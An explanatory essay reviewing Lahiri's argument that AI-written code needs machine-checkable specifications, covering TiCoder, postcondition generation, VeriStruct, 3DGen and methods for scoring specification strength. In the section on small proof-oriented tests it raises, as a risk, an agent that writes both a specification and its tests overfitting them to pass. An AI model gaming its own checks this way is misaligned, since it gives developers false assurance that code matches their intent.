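# Shuvendu Lahiri's case for intent formalization in AI-written code

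## The argument and the four kinds of specification

Shuvendu Lahiri is a senior member of the Research in Software Engineering (RiSE) group at Microsoft Research in Redmond. He built his career on software that tests programs or proves things about them, and his Microsoft page lists tools that the company's teams used to test the .NET libraries and to look for security holes in Windows and Internet Explorer. Since 2022 he has applied that background to AI-written code. He argues that the main obstacle to relying on such code is a shortage of specifications, which are precise, machine-checkable statements of what a program should do.

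Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. In *Intent Formalization*, the March 2026 position paper that sets out his case most fully, Lahiri shows the short Python function that a model typically writes for this request, which keeps one copy of each number. The code runs without error, and a user who wanted [1,3,4] gets no hint that the request could be read two ways. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap.

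The example is older than the position paper. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, including Lahiri, took it from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises for measuring code generation, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). They showed two conditions that GPT-4 had written for the function, one for each reading. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) reported that, on a similar exercise from another collection, GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy when the exercise called for removing every copy. GPT-4 is now an old model, but stronger models face the same difficulty because the request lacks the necessary information, though they can make better guesses or ask the user.

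### The argument

Lahiri does not number his premises, but the argument needs five:

1. A prompt in ordinary language leaves part of the program's behaviour open.
2. People no longer review all the code that AI writes.
3. A machine can check code automatically only against a formal specification.
4. Language models can now draft such specifications.
5. Only the user can say whether a draft matches what he or she meant.

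If all of this holds, then code is cheap, draft specifications are cheap, and the tools for comparing one with the other already exist. What stays scarce is a specification that somebody has good reason to trust. So Lahiri puts the bottleneck at validating specifications, and thinks that better code generation will not remove it. (Elsewhere in the same paper he describes the bottleneck as the absence of specifications. The two descriptions fit together once drafts cost almost nothing, since what is absent is then a validated one.)

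Lahiri supports the claim about review by pointing to "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term for describing a program in plain language and accepting the result with little or no reading. He argues that AI produces code faster than people can examine it, and that the errors are harder to spot than in hand-written code because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests. He offers no measurement of how much AI-written code goes unread, but the argument can still hold if only some of the code that matters ships without a human reading it, because something else then has to catch the mistakes.

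The premise about formal specifications is easier to dispute, because a second model can compare the prompt with the program and flag mismatches without formal notation. Lahiri calls formal specifications "the only scalable mechanism" for checking code against intent once human review disappears. That seems too strong if the aim is to catch some errors, but about right if the aim is a guarantee. A reviewing model that also interprets "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy" will approve the wrong function, while a test that requires the output [1,3,4] will fail it every time.

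The proposal depends mostly on the user's judgment. As Lahiri put it in 2024, no algorithm can establish that a specification matches a person's intent, because the intent is informal and the specification is formal. Programmers can test code against a specification, but they have nothing comparable to test the specification against. People who stopped reading code must now judge specifications instead, which helps only where a specification is easier to judge than the program. That is clearly true of a single example like [1,3,4], but much less clear for a page of logic. Lahiri's answer is to ask users only a few questions, at the points where plausible programs produce different results, and to screen draft specifications with automatic measures of quality.

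### The four levels

Lahiri arranges specifications on a range from partial to complete. Those closer to complete cover more behaviour and require more skill and tooling.

The first kind of specification is a test, which pairs one input with the output the user expects, here [1,2,3,2,4] with [1,3,4]. Running the test checks the function only on that list, so the choice of input matters. Both readings of "remove duplicates" return the same list for [1,2,3], so a test with that input would not resolve the ambiguity. Lahiri wants tests on inputs where code from different models would behave differently. TiCoder, a tool he built with colleagues, looks for such inputs and asks the user to approve or reject the proposed outputs.

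Code contracts are conditions that a programmer writes into the program itself, in an ordinary language such as Python or Java. A precondition must hold when a function starts, a postcondition must hold of its result whenever it finishes, and an invariant must stay true of a data structure between operations. For the duplicates function Lahiri gives a postcondition in two parts, shown here with shorter names:

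```python
assert all(nums.count(n) == 1 for n in out)
assert all(n in out for n in nums if nums.count(n) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result. The computer evaluates both lines whenever the function runs, which adds some running time and catches any violation on the inputs the function receives, but not errors on other inputs.

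Even this short contract is too weak. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], it accepts [4,3,1], which a user who cares about order would reject, and [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. The condition that GPT-4 wrote for the other reading, in the paper by Endres and colleagues, is weaker still. It compares only the number of distinct values in the input and output, so it accepts the original list unchanged. Lahiri worries about validation because a formal specification can be unambiguous and still be wrong.

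Logical contracts belong to verification-aware languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus, in which programmers write specifications beside the code and prove them for all inputs. These languages allow statements that a computer cannot simply execute, for instance about every integer there is. In Dafny, a contract for the duplicates function that also rules out the repeated 1 could be:

```dafny
ensures forall x ::
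  multiset(out)[x] == (if multiset(nums)[x] == 1 then 1 else 0)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs. The line therefore requires, for every integer x, that the result contain x once if the input contains it exactly once, and otherwise not at all. It still leaves the order open. A program verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract, usually with the help of an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. If the proof succeeds, the contract holds for every possible list, before anyone has run the function. But for most non-trivial programs, a person or a model has to do the extra work of supplying intermediate lemmas, loop invariants and "ghost" variables that exist only for the proof.

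At the far end is the domain-specific language (DSL), a notation for one kind of task, complete enough that a tool can generate the program from the specification. Lahiri's example is 3D, a language for data formats. A 3D description of an invented network packet, for instance, might state that the packet opens with a one-byte length field, that the length may not exceed 64, and that exactly that many bytes of content follow. A compiler called EverParse then generates the parser, the code that reads incoming packets and rejects malformed ones. The parser is in C or Rust and comes with a proof that it matches the description and handles memory safely. 3DGen, another system from Lahiri and his colleagues, uses AI to draft such descriptions from the published standards for internet protocols. The guarantee is the strongest of the four, but it doesn't show that the description is right. If the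 standard allows at most 32 bytes of content and the description allows 64, the generated parser will accept 64.

Lahiri treats the levels as complementary. Tests can expose a faulty postcondition, as [1,1,3,4] does above, and postconditions can guide the search for the invariants that a full proof needs. Tests and code contracts work in any mainstream language, so a team can start with them and go further only where the risk justifies the effort.

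### Specification, verification and two neighbouring ideas

Lahiri distinguishes specification from verification. A specification describes what the code should do, and verification checks that the code does it by running tests, evaluating conditions while the program runs, or constructing a proof. Intent formalization covers only specification. Its results go to test runners and provers, which researchers have improved over decades but which need a specification before they can check any code.

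Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, describe a case in which verification succeeded even though the specification was wrong. AI agents had written and proved a library of algorithms from a standard textbook. One algorithm inserts an item into a fixed-size hash table and returns true or false to indicate whether it succeeded. The specification described success precisely and required the table to stay unchanged after a failure, but it didn't limit when insertion could fail. A function that always returned false, even when the table was half empty, would have passed verification. Swamy and Lahiri found notable gaps in the specifications of eight of the 52 algorithms.

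In the position paper, Lahiri distinguishes intent formalization from autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into formal logic. He argues that autoformalization starts from a complete text and aims at full fidelity to it, whereas a prompt is incomplete from the start and the user may want to settle only its most ambiguous points. In 2024 he had distinguished them differently, calling autoformalization the work "closest to" his own and objecting mainly that its researchers scored translations by how closely the wording resembled a reference text, without testing the meaning. The newer distinction fits the duplicates example well but the packet formats less well. An internet standard is a fairly complete text and a parser has to follow all of it, so the two problems look much alike in that case.

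The other related approach is to write specifications in plain prose. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, organises AI coding around requirements in natural language, which makes it easier to trace a piece of code back to the request behind it. Lahiri regards such tools as a useful complement, but objects that the requirements stay informal, so no machine can verify code against them. "The function shall remove duplicates" is as ambiguous in a requirements file as in a prompt. Practitioners have started to address the same weakness. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) advises developers to have an agent draft the specification, mark which claims can become automated tests and which still need human review, and then have a different agent look for flaws in the draft. Marking the testable claims is a first step towards formalizing them, although the advice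 does not specify who confirms that a test captures the claim.

### From a benchmark problem to a "grand challenge"

The core of Lahiri's position dates from August 2022, when he and his colleagues posted the TiCoder preprint, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. They were addressing a problem with OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, which produced plausible programs with no assurance that they did what the user wanted. They added that correctness is hard even to define when the request is ambiguous. The preprint introduced the term "user-intent formalization" and applied it only to tests. Endres and colleagues extended the idea to postconditions in 2023.

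Lahiri's case covered the whole range of specifications by July 2024, when he gave an invited talk at AIware 2024, a conference on AI-powered software in Porto de Galinhas, Brazil. The abstract of *AI-assisted User Intent Formalization for Programs* (2024) runs from tests through postconditions to data formats in 3D, and he gave a talk under the same title at the University of Illinois that November. The abstract addresses a problem of adoption, since ordinary developers find formal specifications hard to write and so miss out on rigorous testing and proof. The 2024 paper on verification-aware languages, which Lahiri presented at the conference Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD), had a technical aim. Code generation had advanced quickly because researchers had shared exercises with automatic scoring, and he wanted the same for generating specifications.

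In 2025 he continued this programme with *AI for Program Specifications* (2025), a talk at the University of Washington in February, and another in Berkeley in May. The Washington abstract repeats much of the Illinois one and adds early results on training models to write specifications.

The position paper appeared in March 2026, as a preprint and on the RiSE group's blog, with "grand challenge" in its title and the shorter name "intent formalization". It kept the duplicates example and the range of specifications from the earlier work but gave a new reason for urgency. Lahiri writes that when Codex appeared in 2021, AI tools completed a line or a small block, and the developer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. Agents now write, test and debug whole features, and the human supervises or just receives the result. Lahiri adds that a gap in the specification of a parser or a payment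 system can do outsized damage, and that models able to write code can write specifications too. He asks researchers and industry for sustained investment and lists seven open problems. He also describes the supporting research as early and mostly confined to benchmark exercises, so the change from presenting intent formalization as a benchmark problem to calling it a grand challenge rests more on how programming has changed than on new experimental results.

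## Generating specifications from informal descriptions

Lahiri relies on experiments with a handful of systems he built with colleagues, at least one for each of his four levels. The systems differ in what they start from and in who or what decides whether a draft specification is right.

### Tests: TiCoder

TiCoder turns a vague request into a few short questions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, set out the procedure:

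1. The user describes a function in ordinary language and gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of candidate tests (100 programs and 50 tests per problem in the benchmark experiments).
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" means that the function has no proper answer for that input, as with the square root of −4.
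5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined" it discards nothing.
6. When the questions run out, the user gets the approved tests and the surviving programs, with those that pass the most generated tests at the top.

To find the test that splits the candidate programs most evenly, TiCoder counts how many programs pass and how many fail each test, then divides the smaller number by the larger. An even split scores 1 and a unanimous result scores 0, so either answer to a high-scoring test will remove a good share of the candidates. The score ignores programs that crash, so it can lead TiCoder to waste a question. In one exercise, 8 programs passed a test on an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. That test had the highest score, 8/11 or 0.73, but the question removed no programs because the function had no defined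 result for an empty list.

Lahiri illustrates the loop with the request "find the shared elements from two lists". Suppose the model has written three programs:

| What the program does | Result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
| Returns each shared value once | [2,3] | [2] |
| Keeps every item of the first list that occurs in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| Pairs off equal items and returns one from each pair | [2,3] | [2,2] |

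In Lahiri's example, the user approves [2,3] for the left-hand pair of lists and rejects [2,2] for the right-hand pair. The approval removes none of these programs, but the rejection removes two, leaving the one that returns each shared value once. A program that drops repeated values altogether and returns an empty list would also remain, because the user has ruled out only [2,2]. In another version of TiCoder, the user supplies the correct output, here [2], which would remove that program too.

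Fakhoury and colleagues tried both versions on 15 people, who each did three short Python exercises from the standard MBPP collection. Each exercise came with one correct program and four faulty ones from GPT-3.5, and the participant had to find the correct one. With an ordinary assistant, participants saw all five programs, while with TiCoder they first judged two tests and then saw only the programs that agreed with their answers. They judged the code correctly 40% of the time with the ordinary assistant and 84% with the yes-or-no version of TiCoder (p = 0.001). Their self-reported cognitive load fell from 45 to 28 on a 100-point scale (p = 0.007), and they took no longer.

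That is a large effect, but each percentage is based on 15 judgments. The researchers also picked the tests in advance so that each exposed one or two faulty programs. The study therefore shows that good questions help people, but not how often TiCoder finds them.

The version in which users supplied the output did less well, at 64%, not significantly better than the ordinary assistant. In one exercise, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that people might also have approved a test with the wrong answer 3. This is a problem for a proposal that depends on the user's judgment, because one wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

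To test TiCoder on more problems, the researchers replaced the user with each problem's reference solution, which never makes a mistake. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the top-ranked program was correct for 48% of the MBPP problems before any questions, 68% after one yes-or-no question and 82% after five. With GPT-4-turbo, the figures were 70%, 81% and 83%. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions for the version where the user supplies outputs, but the full results for seven models average about 33 points, and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models gained only 16 to 22. TiCoder selects among programs the model has already written, so it improves accuracy less when the model's first attempt is usually right.

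Another comparison supports Lahiri's preference for specifications a machine can run. On HumanEval, GPT-4-32k solved 65% of the problems when its prompt included one of the benchmark's own tests, and 70% when it included all of them. After one TiCoder question, it solved 76%. TiCoder ran the test and discarded programs inconsistent with the user's answer, whereas the model could still generate code that failed a test in its prompt.

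### Code contracts: postconditions and class invariants

Endres and colleagues asked models to write postconditions from the comments that describe a function, starting with the 164 HumanEval exercises and a much larger set of tests. When they asked GPT-4 for a full postcondition, 63% of its attempts were sound, meaning they accepted the correct program on every test, and the sound ones rejected 85% of a set of wrong programs on average. When they asked for a simple postcondition covering one aspect of the function, more were sound (77%), but they rejected fewer of the wrong programs (52%). Nearly half of the simple postconditions the researchers examined by hand included a check on the result's type, for instance that it is an integer, and such checks caught few errors.

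They then turned to Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from large Java projects, and used the 525 that they could reproduce with a suitable version of Java. For each function that a bug fix had changed, GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, wrote ten postconditions from the comments and surrounding code, once with the faulty function in the prompt and once without. One success involved a text formatter from the Apache Commons CLI library. Its documentation gave a maximum number of characters per line, but a bug made later lines too long. Without seeing the faulty code, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed the maximum.

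Endres and colleagues counted a bug as caught if a postcondition passed every test on the repaired function and failed at least one on the faulty function. The postconditions from both models and both prompts together caught 64 bugs (12.2%), which is the "one in eight" in Lahiri's position paper. GPT-4 alone caught at most 47 bugs (9%) with one prompt, and 35 when it didn't see the faulty code.

The postconditions plausibly caught these bugs, but a postcondition can pass every available test and still reject correct behaviour on some other input. A developer looking for an unknown bug would also lack two things the benchmark supplied, the test that triggers the bug and the repaired function that shows which alarms are genuine. With the better prompt, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled but only 39% were sound, so about a third of all its postconditions would have run and raised an alarm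 on correct code.

Lahiri adds that the postconditions caught bugs that Daikon had missed. Daikon is an older tool that monitors a program as it runs and reports conditions that held every time. It infers these conditions from what the code does, so it may record a fault as a rule. Endres and colleagues found that it distinguished the faulty function from the repaired one in only three cases, and two of those conditions were wrong in general. One required a result close to either 1.0 or 1.5, the values that happened to occur in the tests. But they ran Daikon only on 101 bugs already caught by the language models' postconditions or by TOGA, a neural tool that predicts the expected outcome of a test, so the comparison could not reveal bugs that only Daikon would find. The comparison with TOGA is more informative. The postconditions alone caught 59 of the 101 bugs, TOGA alone caught 37, and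 both methods caught the other five, so the two methods find mostly different bugs.

*ClassInvGen* (2025) extends the approach to class invariants, which apply to every object of a given type. In a queue stored in an array, for example, the position of the first item must always lie inside the array. Lahiri argues that one good invariant can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions, which would leave people much less to review. The system combines a language model with program analysis and test runs, and the researchers tried it on standard C++ data structures and on the source code of Z3, a widely used SMT solver. One limitation they list is that developers still need to validate the invariants.

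### Logical contracts: VeriStruct and VeriSpecGen

*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) moves from single functions to whole data structures, written in Rust and checked with Verus. The user supplies finished code and unit tests. OpenAI's o1 model then adds what Verus needs for a proof: a mathematical description of the data structure, its invariants, a contract for each function and hints for the prover. Verus checks the result, and VeriStruct returns any error to the model with advice on that type of error, for up to five rounds.

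VeriStruct completed 10 of 11 modules and verified 128 of 129 functions, counting test functions. The modules were small, with 5 to 21 functions each, and included a bitmap, a tree-based map and a read-write lock. The model VeriStruct uses completed four modules without VeriStruct's workflow. Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed eight.

Verus proved that the code satisfies the contracts that o1 wrote, and that the assertions in the unit tests follow from those contracts. The tests help make the contracts stronger, because when an assertion fails, VeriStruct prompts the model to strengthen the contract of the function called just before it. For behaviour the tests don't cover, the model can rely only on the code. One of the modules is a ring buffer, a queue stored in a circular array, which counts as full when one slot is still empty, and its contract specifies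 this behaviour. If a programmer had left the slot empty by mistake and written no test for it, o1 could have produced the same contract and Verus would have proved that the code satisfies it. Sun and colleagues counted proofs and did not measure how much wrong behaviour the contracts would reject. Their result is good evidence that models can write annotations that satisfy a prover, but weaker evidence for intent formalization, since VeriStruct starts from code rather than from an informal request.

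*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system built at Amazon Web Services that turns informal descriptions into specifications in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A model first splits the description into single requirements. For "find the most frequent element", these might be that the list is not empty, that no other element occurs more often, and that a stated rule settles ties. The model then writes tests for each requirement, including wrong outputs that the specification should reject, and records which requirement each test belongs to. Lean checks the draft specification against the tests. If the tie rule picks 1 from the list [1,2] but the draft also accepts 2, the record links the failed test to the tie rule, and the model repairs only that clause. Once the draft passes, the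 model looks for new tests that might break it.

On VERINA, a benchmark of programming problems in Lean, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a correct specification for 59.0% of the problems in a single attempt and for 86.6% with VeriSpecGen. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts. The model reached 72.2% when it could revise its work up to 25 times on its own judgment, and 73.8% when it revised in response to tests without the link to requirements. The link made more difference for a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, apparently because weaker models need to know which part of a specification to fix. That model scored 29.3% in one attempt, fell to 20.9% when it revised from test results alone, and reached 50.3% with the full system.

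Nobody consults the user in this loop. In the main experiment, a language model wrote the program that supplied the expected outputs for the tests. If the model misreads the request, its program, tests and specification can all contain the same mistake and agree with one another. VERINA's hidden tests would expose the mistake in an experiment, but an ordinary project has no such tests.

### Domain-specific languages: 3DGen

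Internet standards describe in prose and diagrams how to lay out a message in bytes. Programmers usually turn these descriptions into parsing code by hand, and their mistakes are a common source of security holes. Microsoft already uses 3D, the format language described earlier, for networking code in Windows, but engineers took 18 months to write about 5,000 lines of 3D. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses three agents, all running GPT-4-32k, to shorten this work. One reads the standard and explains the format, another uses the 3D manual to write the specification, and a third runs the tools and reports errors to the others.

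To test a draft description, 3DGen uses the Z3 solver to construct packets that the draft accepts and packets that it rejects. Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, then checks which packets are valid. If the draft's results differ from Wireshark's, the agents revise the draft. The solver can also compare two descriptions and either find a packet on which they differ or prove that they accept the same packets.

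The researchers ran 3DGen on 20 formats, including those for UDP, TCP, IPv4, IPv6, DHCP and Ethernet frames, with five attempts at each. At first it produced a description that passed all the tests for nine formats. For the other 11, the researchers concluded that Wireshark had mislabelled packets as valid when the standards rule them out. Two of the researchers checked the standards and corrected the labels by hand. At least one description then passed for every format. Some of the corrections were matters of interpretation. For example, the standard for RTP, a protocol for streaming audio and video, gives the version it defines as two. The researchers admit that this is not a strict requirement, but they relabelled packets with other version numbers as invalid.

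EverParse's proof covers only the step from the 3D description to the C code, so the result still depends on how well the agents read the standard. Network protocols normally send the more significant byte of a number first. If a description gets this order wrong, the verified parser will read a segment size of 1,460 as 46,085.

EverParse's developers had already written descriptions of seven formats by hand, and comparing 3DGen's descriptions with these was a stricter check than the test packets. The two versions matched for IPv6 and Ethernet. For UDP, ICMP and VXLAN, the comparison revealed errors in the handwritten descriptions, and EverParse's maintainers accepted the corrections. 3DGen's descriptions of TCP and IPv4 had passed every test but were too permissive, because they lacked constraints that the handwritten ones contained. The agents produced an equivalent description of IPv4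 once they had tests derived from the handwritten version. The other 13 formats had no handwritten description, and some of 3DGen's descriptions of those may also be too permissive.

### How independent the evidence is

Lahiri describes this research as "multiple independent lines" of work. The lines are technically separate, with different languages, checkers and kinds of specification, and his case is stronger because the approach works to some extent at each level. But he co-wrote the papers on TiCoder, the postconditions, ClassInvGen, VeriStruct and 3DGen, and Sarah Fakhoury co-wrote three of the five. EverParse began as other people's work, though two of its creators also co-wrote the 3DGen paper. For the most part, then, an overlapping group of people built the tools, chose the exercises and decided what counted as success. VeriSpecGen is the exception, since it shares no authors with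 those papers. It supports the claim that models can draft formal specifications from prose and improve them with tests, but it appeared a month after the position paper, so it was not part of Lahiri's evidence.

The position paper also overstates how broad some of the results were. It refers to "15 professional developers" in the TiCoder study, although nine of them came from academia. It says that VeriStruct handled linked lists, hash maps and B-trees, and that 3DGen covered DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC, but the original papers list none of these among their modules and formats. The main figures are unaffected, apart from the pooled "one in eight".

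Scale is a bigger limitation. HumanEval, MBPP and VERINA consist of short, self-contained functions. When Endres and colleagues moved from HumanEval to real Java projects, using the same kind of prompt without the function's code, the share of GPT-4's postconditions that were sound fell from 77% to 32%. Newer models would surely do better on both, but that drop is the best indication in these papers of how much harder real software is. 3DGen worked from real standards, but only on message formats, and committees had already spent years making those documents precise.

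TiCoder is also the only one of these systems that researchers tested by asking people questions, but the researchers told participants what the function should do. The other experiments used a reference program, a set of tests or Wireshark in place of a user. The results make a good case that models can draft useful specifications when there is a reliable way to check them. Lahiri proposes that users do the checking, but the experiments tested users only on single examples, and some made mistakes even then.

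## Checking whether a specification matches the intent

If only the user can say whether a specification is right, an automatic check needs a substitute for the user's judgment. In 2024 Lahiri used a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output the user wants. Someone still has to confirm that the tests are correct, but a few trusted tests can screen any number of draft specifications, even before anyone has written the program.

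### Scoring a specification against tests

A specification is sound if it accepts the correct output in every test. To measure completeness, a script alters each correct output in up to five ways and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects:

completeness = rejected mutants ÷ all mutants

A specification that accepts everything is sound but scores 0 for completeness, and one that rejects everything scores 1 but is unsound. To make the alterations, the script flips true to false, moves an integer up or down by at most 10, changes or adds a character in a string, and drops or inserts an item in a list.

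Endres and colleagues had already used both measures for Python, running each postcondition on the results of wrong programs. Some Dafny conditions cannot be executed, so Lahiri uses the program verifier instead. His script keeps the function's contract but replaces its body with a few lines that set the input and return the output from the test. If Dafny can prove the contract for this stub, the specification accepts that output. The script then substitutes a mutated output, for which the proof should fail.

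A failed proof can also mean that the solver gave up. To address this, Lahiri scores completeness only after Dafny has proved the contract for all the correct outputs. The new proof differs in a single value, so he conjectures that a failure nearly always means a real rejection. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a successor for Java that Lahiri co-wrote, removes the need for this conjecture. Its tool counts a rejection only when the verifier proves that the specification excludes the output, and it omits undecided cases from the score.

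Lahiri's main example is SharedElements, a function that returns the values two arrays have in common. GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for it, and human reviewers had labelled the specification strong. One clause forbids repeats in the result. The other is:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

This requires every value in the result to occur in both arrays. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right result is [4,5]. The specification accepts [4,5] and rejects [6], but it also accepts [4] and [5], because neither clause requires every shared value to appear. An empty list would also pass. The specification scores 0.6, which corresponds to rejecting three of five mutants. Replacing the implication `==>` with the bi-implication `<==>` fixes this, since a value must then be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. The clause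 against repeats is still needed, because [4,4,5] would pass without it.

The position paper presents this example as evidence of the power of automatic measures, but it doesn't apply them to its own postcondition for removing duplicates. That postcondition forbids missing values but allows repeats, so it accepts [1,1,3,4] when the correct output is [1,3,4]. The SharedElements specification has the opposite problem, since it forbids repeats but allows missing values.

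The 2024 script might have missed the problem. The postcondition rejects any list made by dropping an item from [1,3,4] or by inserting a 2 or a 7, so the script would expose the gap only if it inserted a second 1, 3 or 4. It inserts values at random, so the five mutants could all miss the gap, and the postcondition would then get a perfect score of 1. The script also never reorders a list, so it could not show that the postcondition accepts [4,3,1]. Requiring the result to equal `[n for n in nums if nums.count(n) == 1]` would fix both problems, but that expression is already a program for the task, and anyone able to check it could have checked the code directly.

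### How the scores compare with human labels

Lahiri tried the measures on MBPP-DFY, a set of 153 Dafny problems from an earlier project of Misu's. That project's authors had labelled the specifications by hand as wrong, weak or strong. Lahiri's script could handle 64 of the 153 problems. With a few exceptions, specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 for completeness and those labelled weak scored below it. He reports agreement in a "large majority" of cases but gives no count.

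Three of the specifications labelled strong turned out to be too weak, including SharedElements. Another, for finding the largest difference between any two items in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so for [1,5,9] it would accept 100 as well as the correct answer, 8. The third, for removing one array's items from another, also used an implication where it needed a bi-implication.

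Three other specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because the tests were wrong. The dataset's creators had miscopied expected outputs from the original Python exercises, giving the cube of 5 as 25, for example. The check can show that a specification and a test disagree, but a person has to determine which one is wrong. Lahiri's position paper instead describes these cases as "two inconsistent specifications introduced by copy-paste errors", which gives a different number and places the fault in the specifications rather than the tests.

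The same paper concludes that automated metrics can evaluate specifications "at or above expert level". In the 2024 results, the measures caught three weaknesses that reviewers had missed, but the results don't show how often the measures are wrong, and the script could not score 89 of the 153 specifications. Misu and colleagues compared automatic and human judgments more directly. Two doctoral students, each with seven years of Java experience, rated 100 specifications that had passed a verifier. The automatic verdict on the postconditions matched the students' agreed judgment of overall adequacy in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs. This level of agreement is good enough for a second opinion, but it doesn't support the claim about expert level.

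The measures do show that a successful proof can mean little. Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, and nearly 23% had no postcondition. In one example, a function swaps upper and lower case, but the contract requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital, so it would allow "a" to become "Q".

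Coding agents that could see their scores did better. On tests it had not seen, OpenAI's Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, met the three-quarters standard on 75% of one benchmark's tasks, up from 60%. But the agents wrote these specifications from finished code, and the same code supplied the "correct" outputs. Any bug in that code would have counted as intended behaviour, so the scores measure how well the specifications match the program, not what the user wanted.

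All these scores depend on the tests. If no test includes a negative number, a specification can be wrong about negative numbers and still score perfectly. The position paper adds that mutants should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make.

Many of the 89 failures came from the script's crude parsing of Dafny files, but others came from limits in the verifier and are harder to fix. A specification might define the number of true values in a list recursively, as the first item's contribution plus the count for the rest. Dafny unfolds such a definition only a limited number of times, which is enough for a general proof by induction, but a concrete list of 20 items needs about 20 unfoldings. Statements about "some" or "every" number cause similar trouble. To confirm that 97 is prime, the solver has to check every divisor up to 96, and it may not do so without hints.

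### Small proofs and random tests

In April 2026, Swamy and Lahiri asked whether a contract is strong enough to prove the right output, rather than whether it rejects particular wrong ones. A small proof-oriented test calls a verified function on a small input, such as a sort function on [3,1,2], and the verifier must prove from the contract alone that the result is [1,2,3]. The proof cannot succeed if the contract allows any other result, so one test covers every wrong output for its input without using mutants. The remove-duplicates postcondition would fail such a test on [1,2,3,2,4] because it allows [1,1,3,4].

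These tests need proofs. Even the sorting example requires a lemma showing that [1,2,3] is the only sorted arrangement of those three numbers. Writing these proofs had made the method hard to use at scale, but AI agents now write them.

This is how Swamy and Lahiri found the gaps in eight of 52 textbook algorithms. The worst was in Prim's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The test used a triangle whose links have weights 1, 2 and 3, so the right answer is the two lightest links, with a total weight of 3. The verifier could not prove this because the contract fixed only the sizes of the output arrays and a few boundary values. It didn't require the output to connect the points or to minimize the total weight. An implementation could have returned a wrong tree and still passed verification. After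 several rounds of work, the agents strengthened the contract and proved the test.

The other 44 algorithms passed, though Swamy and Lahiri warn that small tests may have missed gaps there too. They also see a risk of overfitting. An agent that writes both the specification and its tests could describe sorting only for lists of three items and pass every test on such lists. They have not seen this happen, but they suggest giving the two jobs to different agents and hiding the tests from the one that writes the specification.

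In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey tried small proof-oriented tests in Lean and found that they took too much effort. Lean's logic is richer than Dafny's, so solvers can handle less of it automatically, and a person or an AI agent has to construct the remaining proofs. They estimate that the effort needed for dozens of these tests in Dafny is barely enough for three or four in Lean.

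Feng and Sergey therefore look for counterexamples instead of proofs. For each test, they check whether the specification allows the input, accepts the intended output and rejects every other output. Property-based testing, a technique from 2000, tries many generated values and reports any that break a stated rule. Random outputs rarely expose a gap, so Feng and Sergey make small changes to the correct output, much as Lahiri's script does. But Lean evaluates the specification directly on each altered output, which takes far less computation than a proof.

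They applied this to 188 specifications from VERINA, the benchmark on which Ye and colleagues tested VeriSpecGen, and 104 from a similar benchmark called CLEVER. They found that 13 of the VERINA specifications and 18 of the CLEVER ones were too weak, about 10% of the total. People had written and vetted these published reference specifications, and the maintainers of both benchmarks acknowledged the faults. One VERINA task asks for the last position of a value in a sorted array, or −1 if the value is absent. The specification covers results of −1 and results of 0 or more, but not results below −1, so a program that always returned −2 would satisfy it.

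The post doesn't report how many gaps each method finds on the same specifications, so the case for testing over Lahiri's symbolic approach depends on testing taking less effort. Feng and Sergey accept that testing cannot prove a specification complete, but reply that proofs give no certainty here either, because proofs are also only as good as the chosen examples.

Feng and Sergey's requirement that a specification reject every output except the expected one also works only if there is a single right answer. Lahiri considered the same requirement in 2024 and decided against it, because [4,5] and [5,4] are both acceptable lists of shared elements. Feng and Sergey acknowledge the problem and suggest letting the user state which outputs count as equivalent.

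### Agreement between two formalizations

All of these methods need somebody to supply correct outputs. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove that need. A model formalizes the same request in two notations, and their system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other notation.

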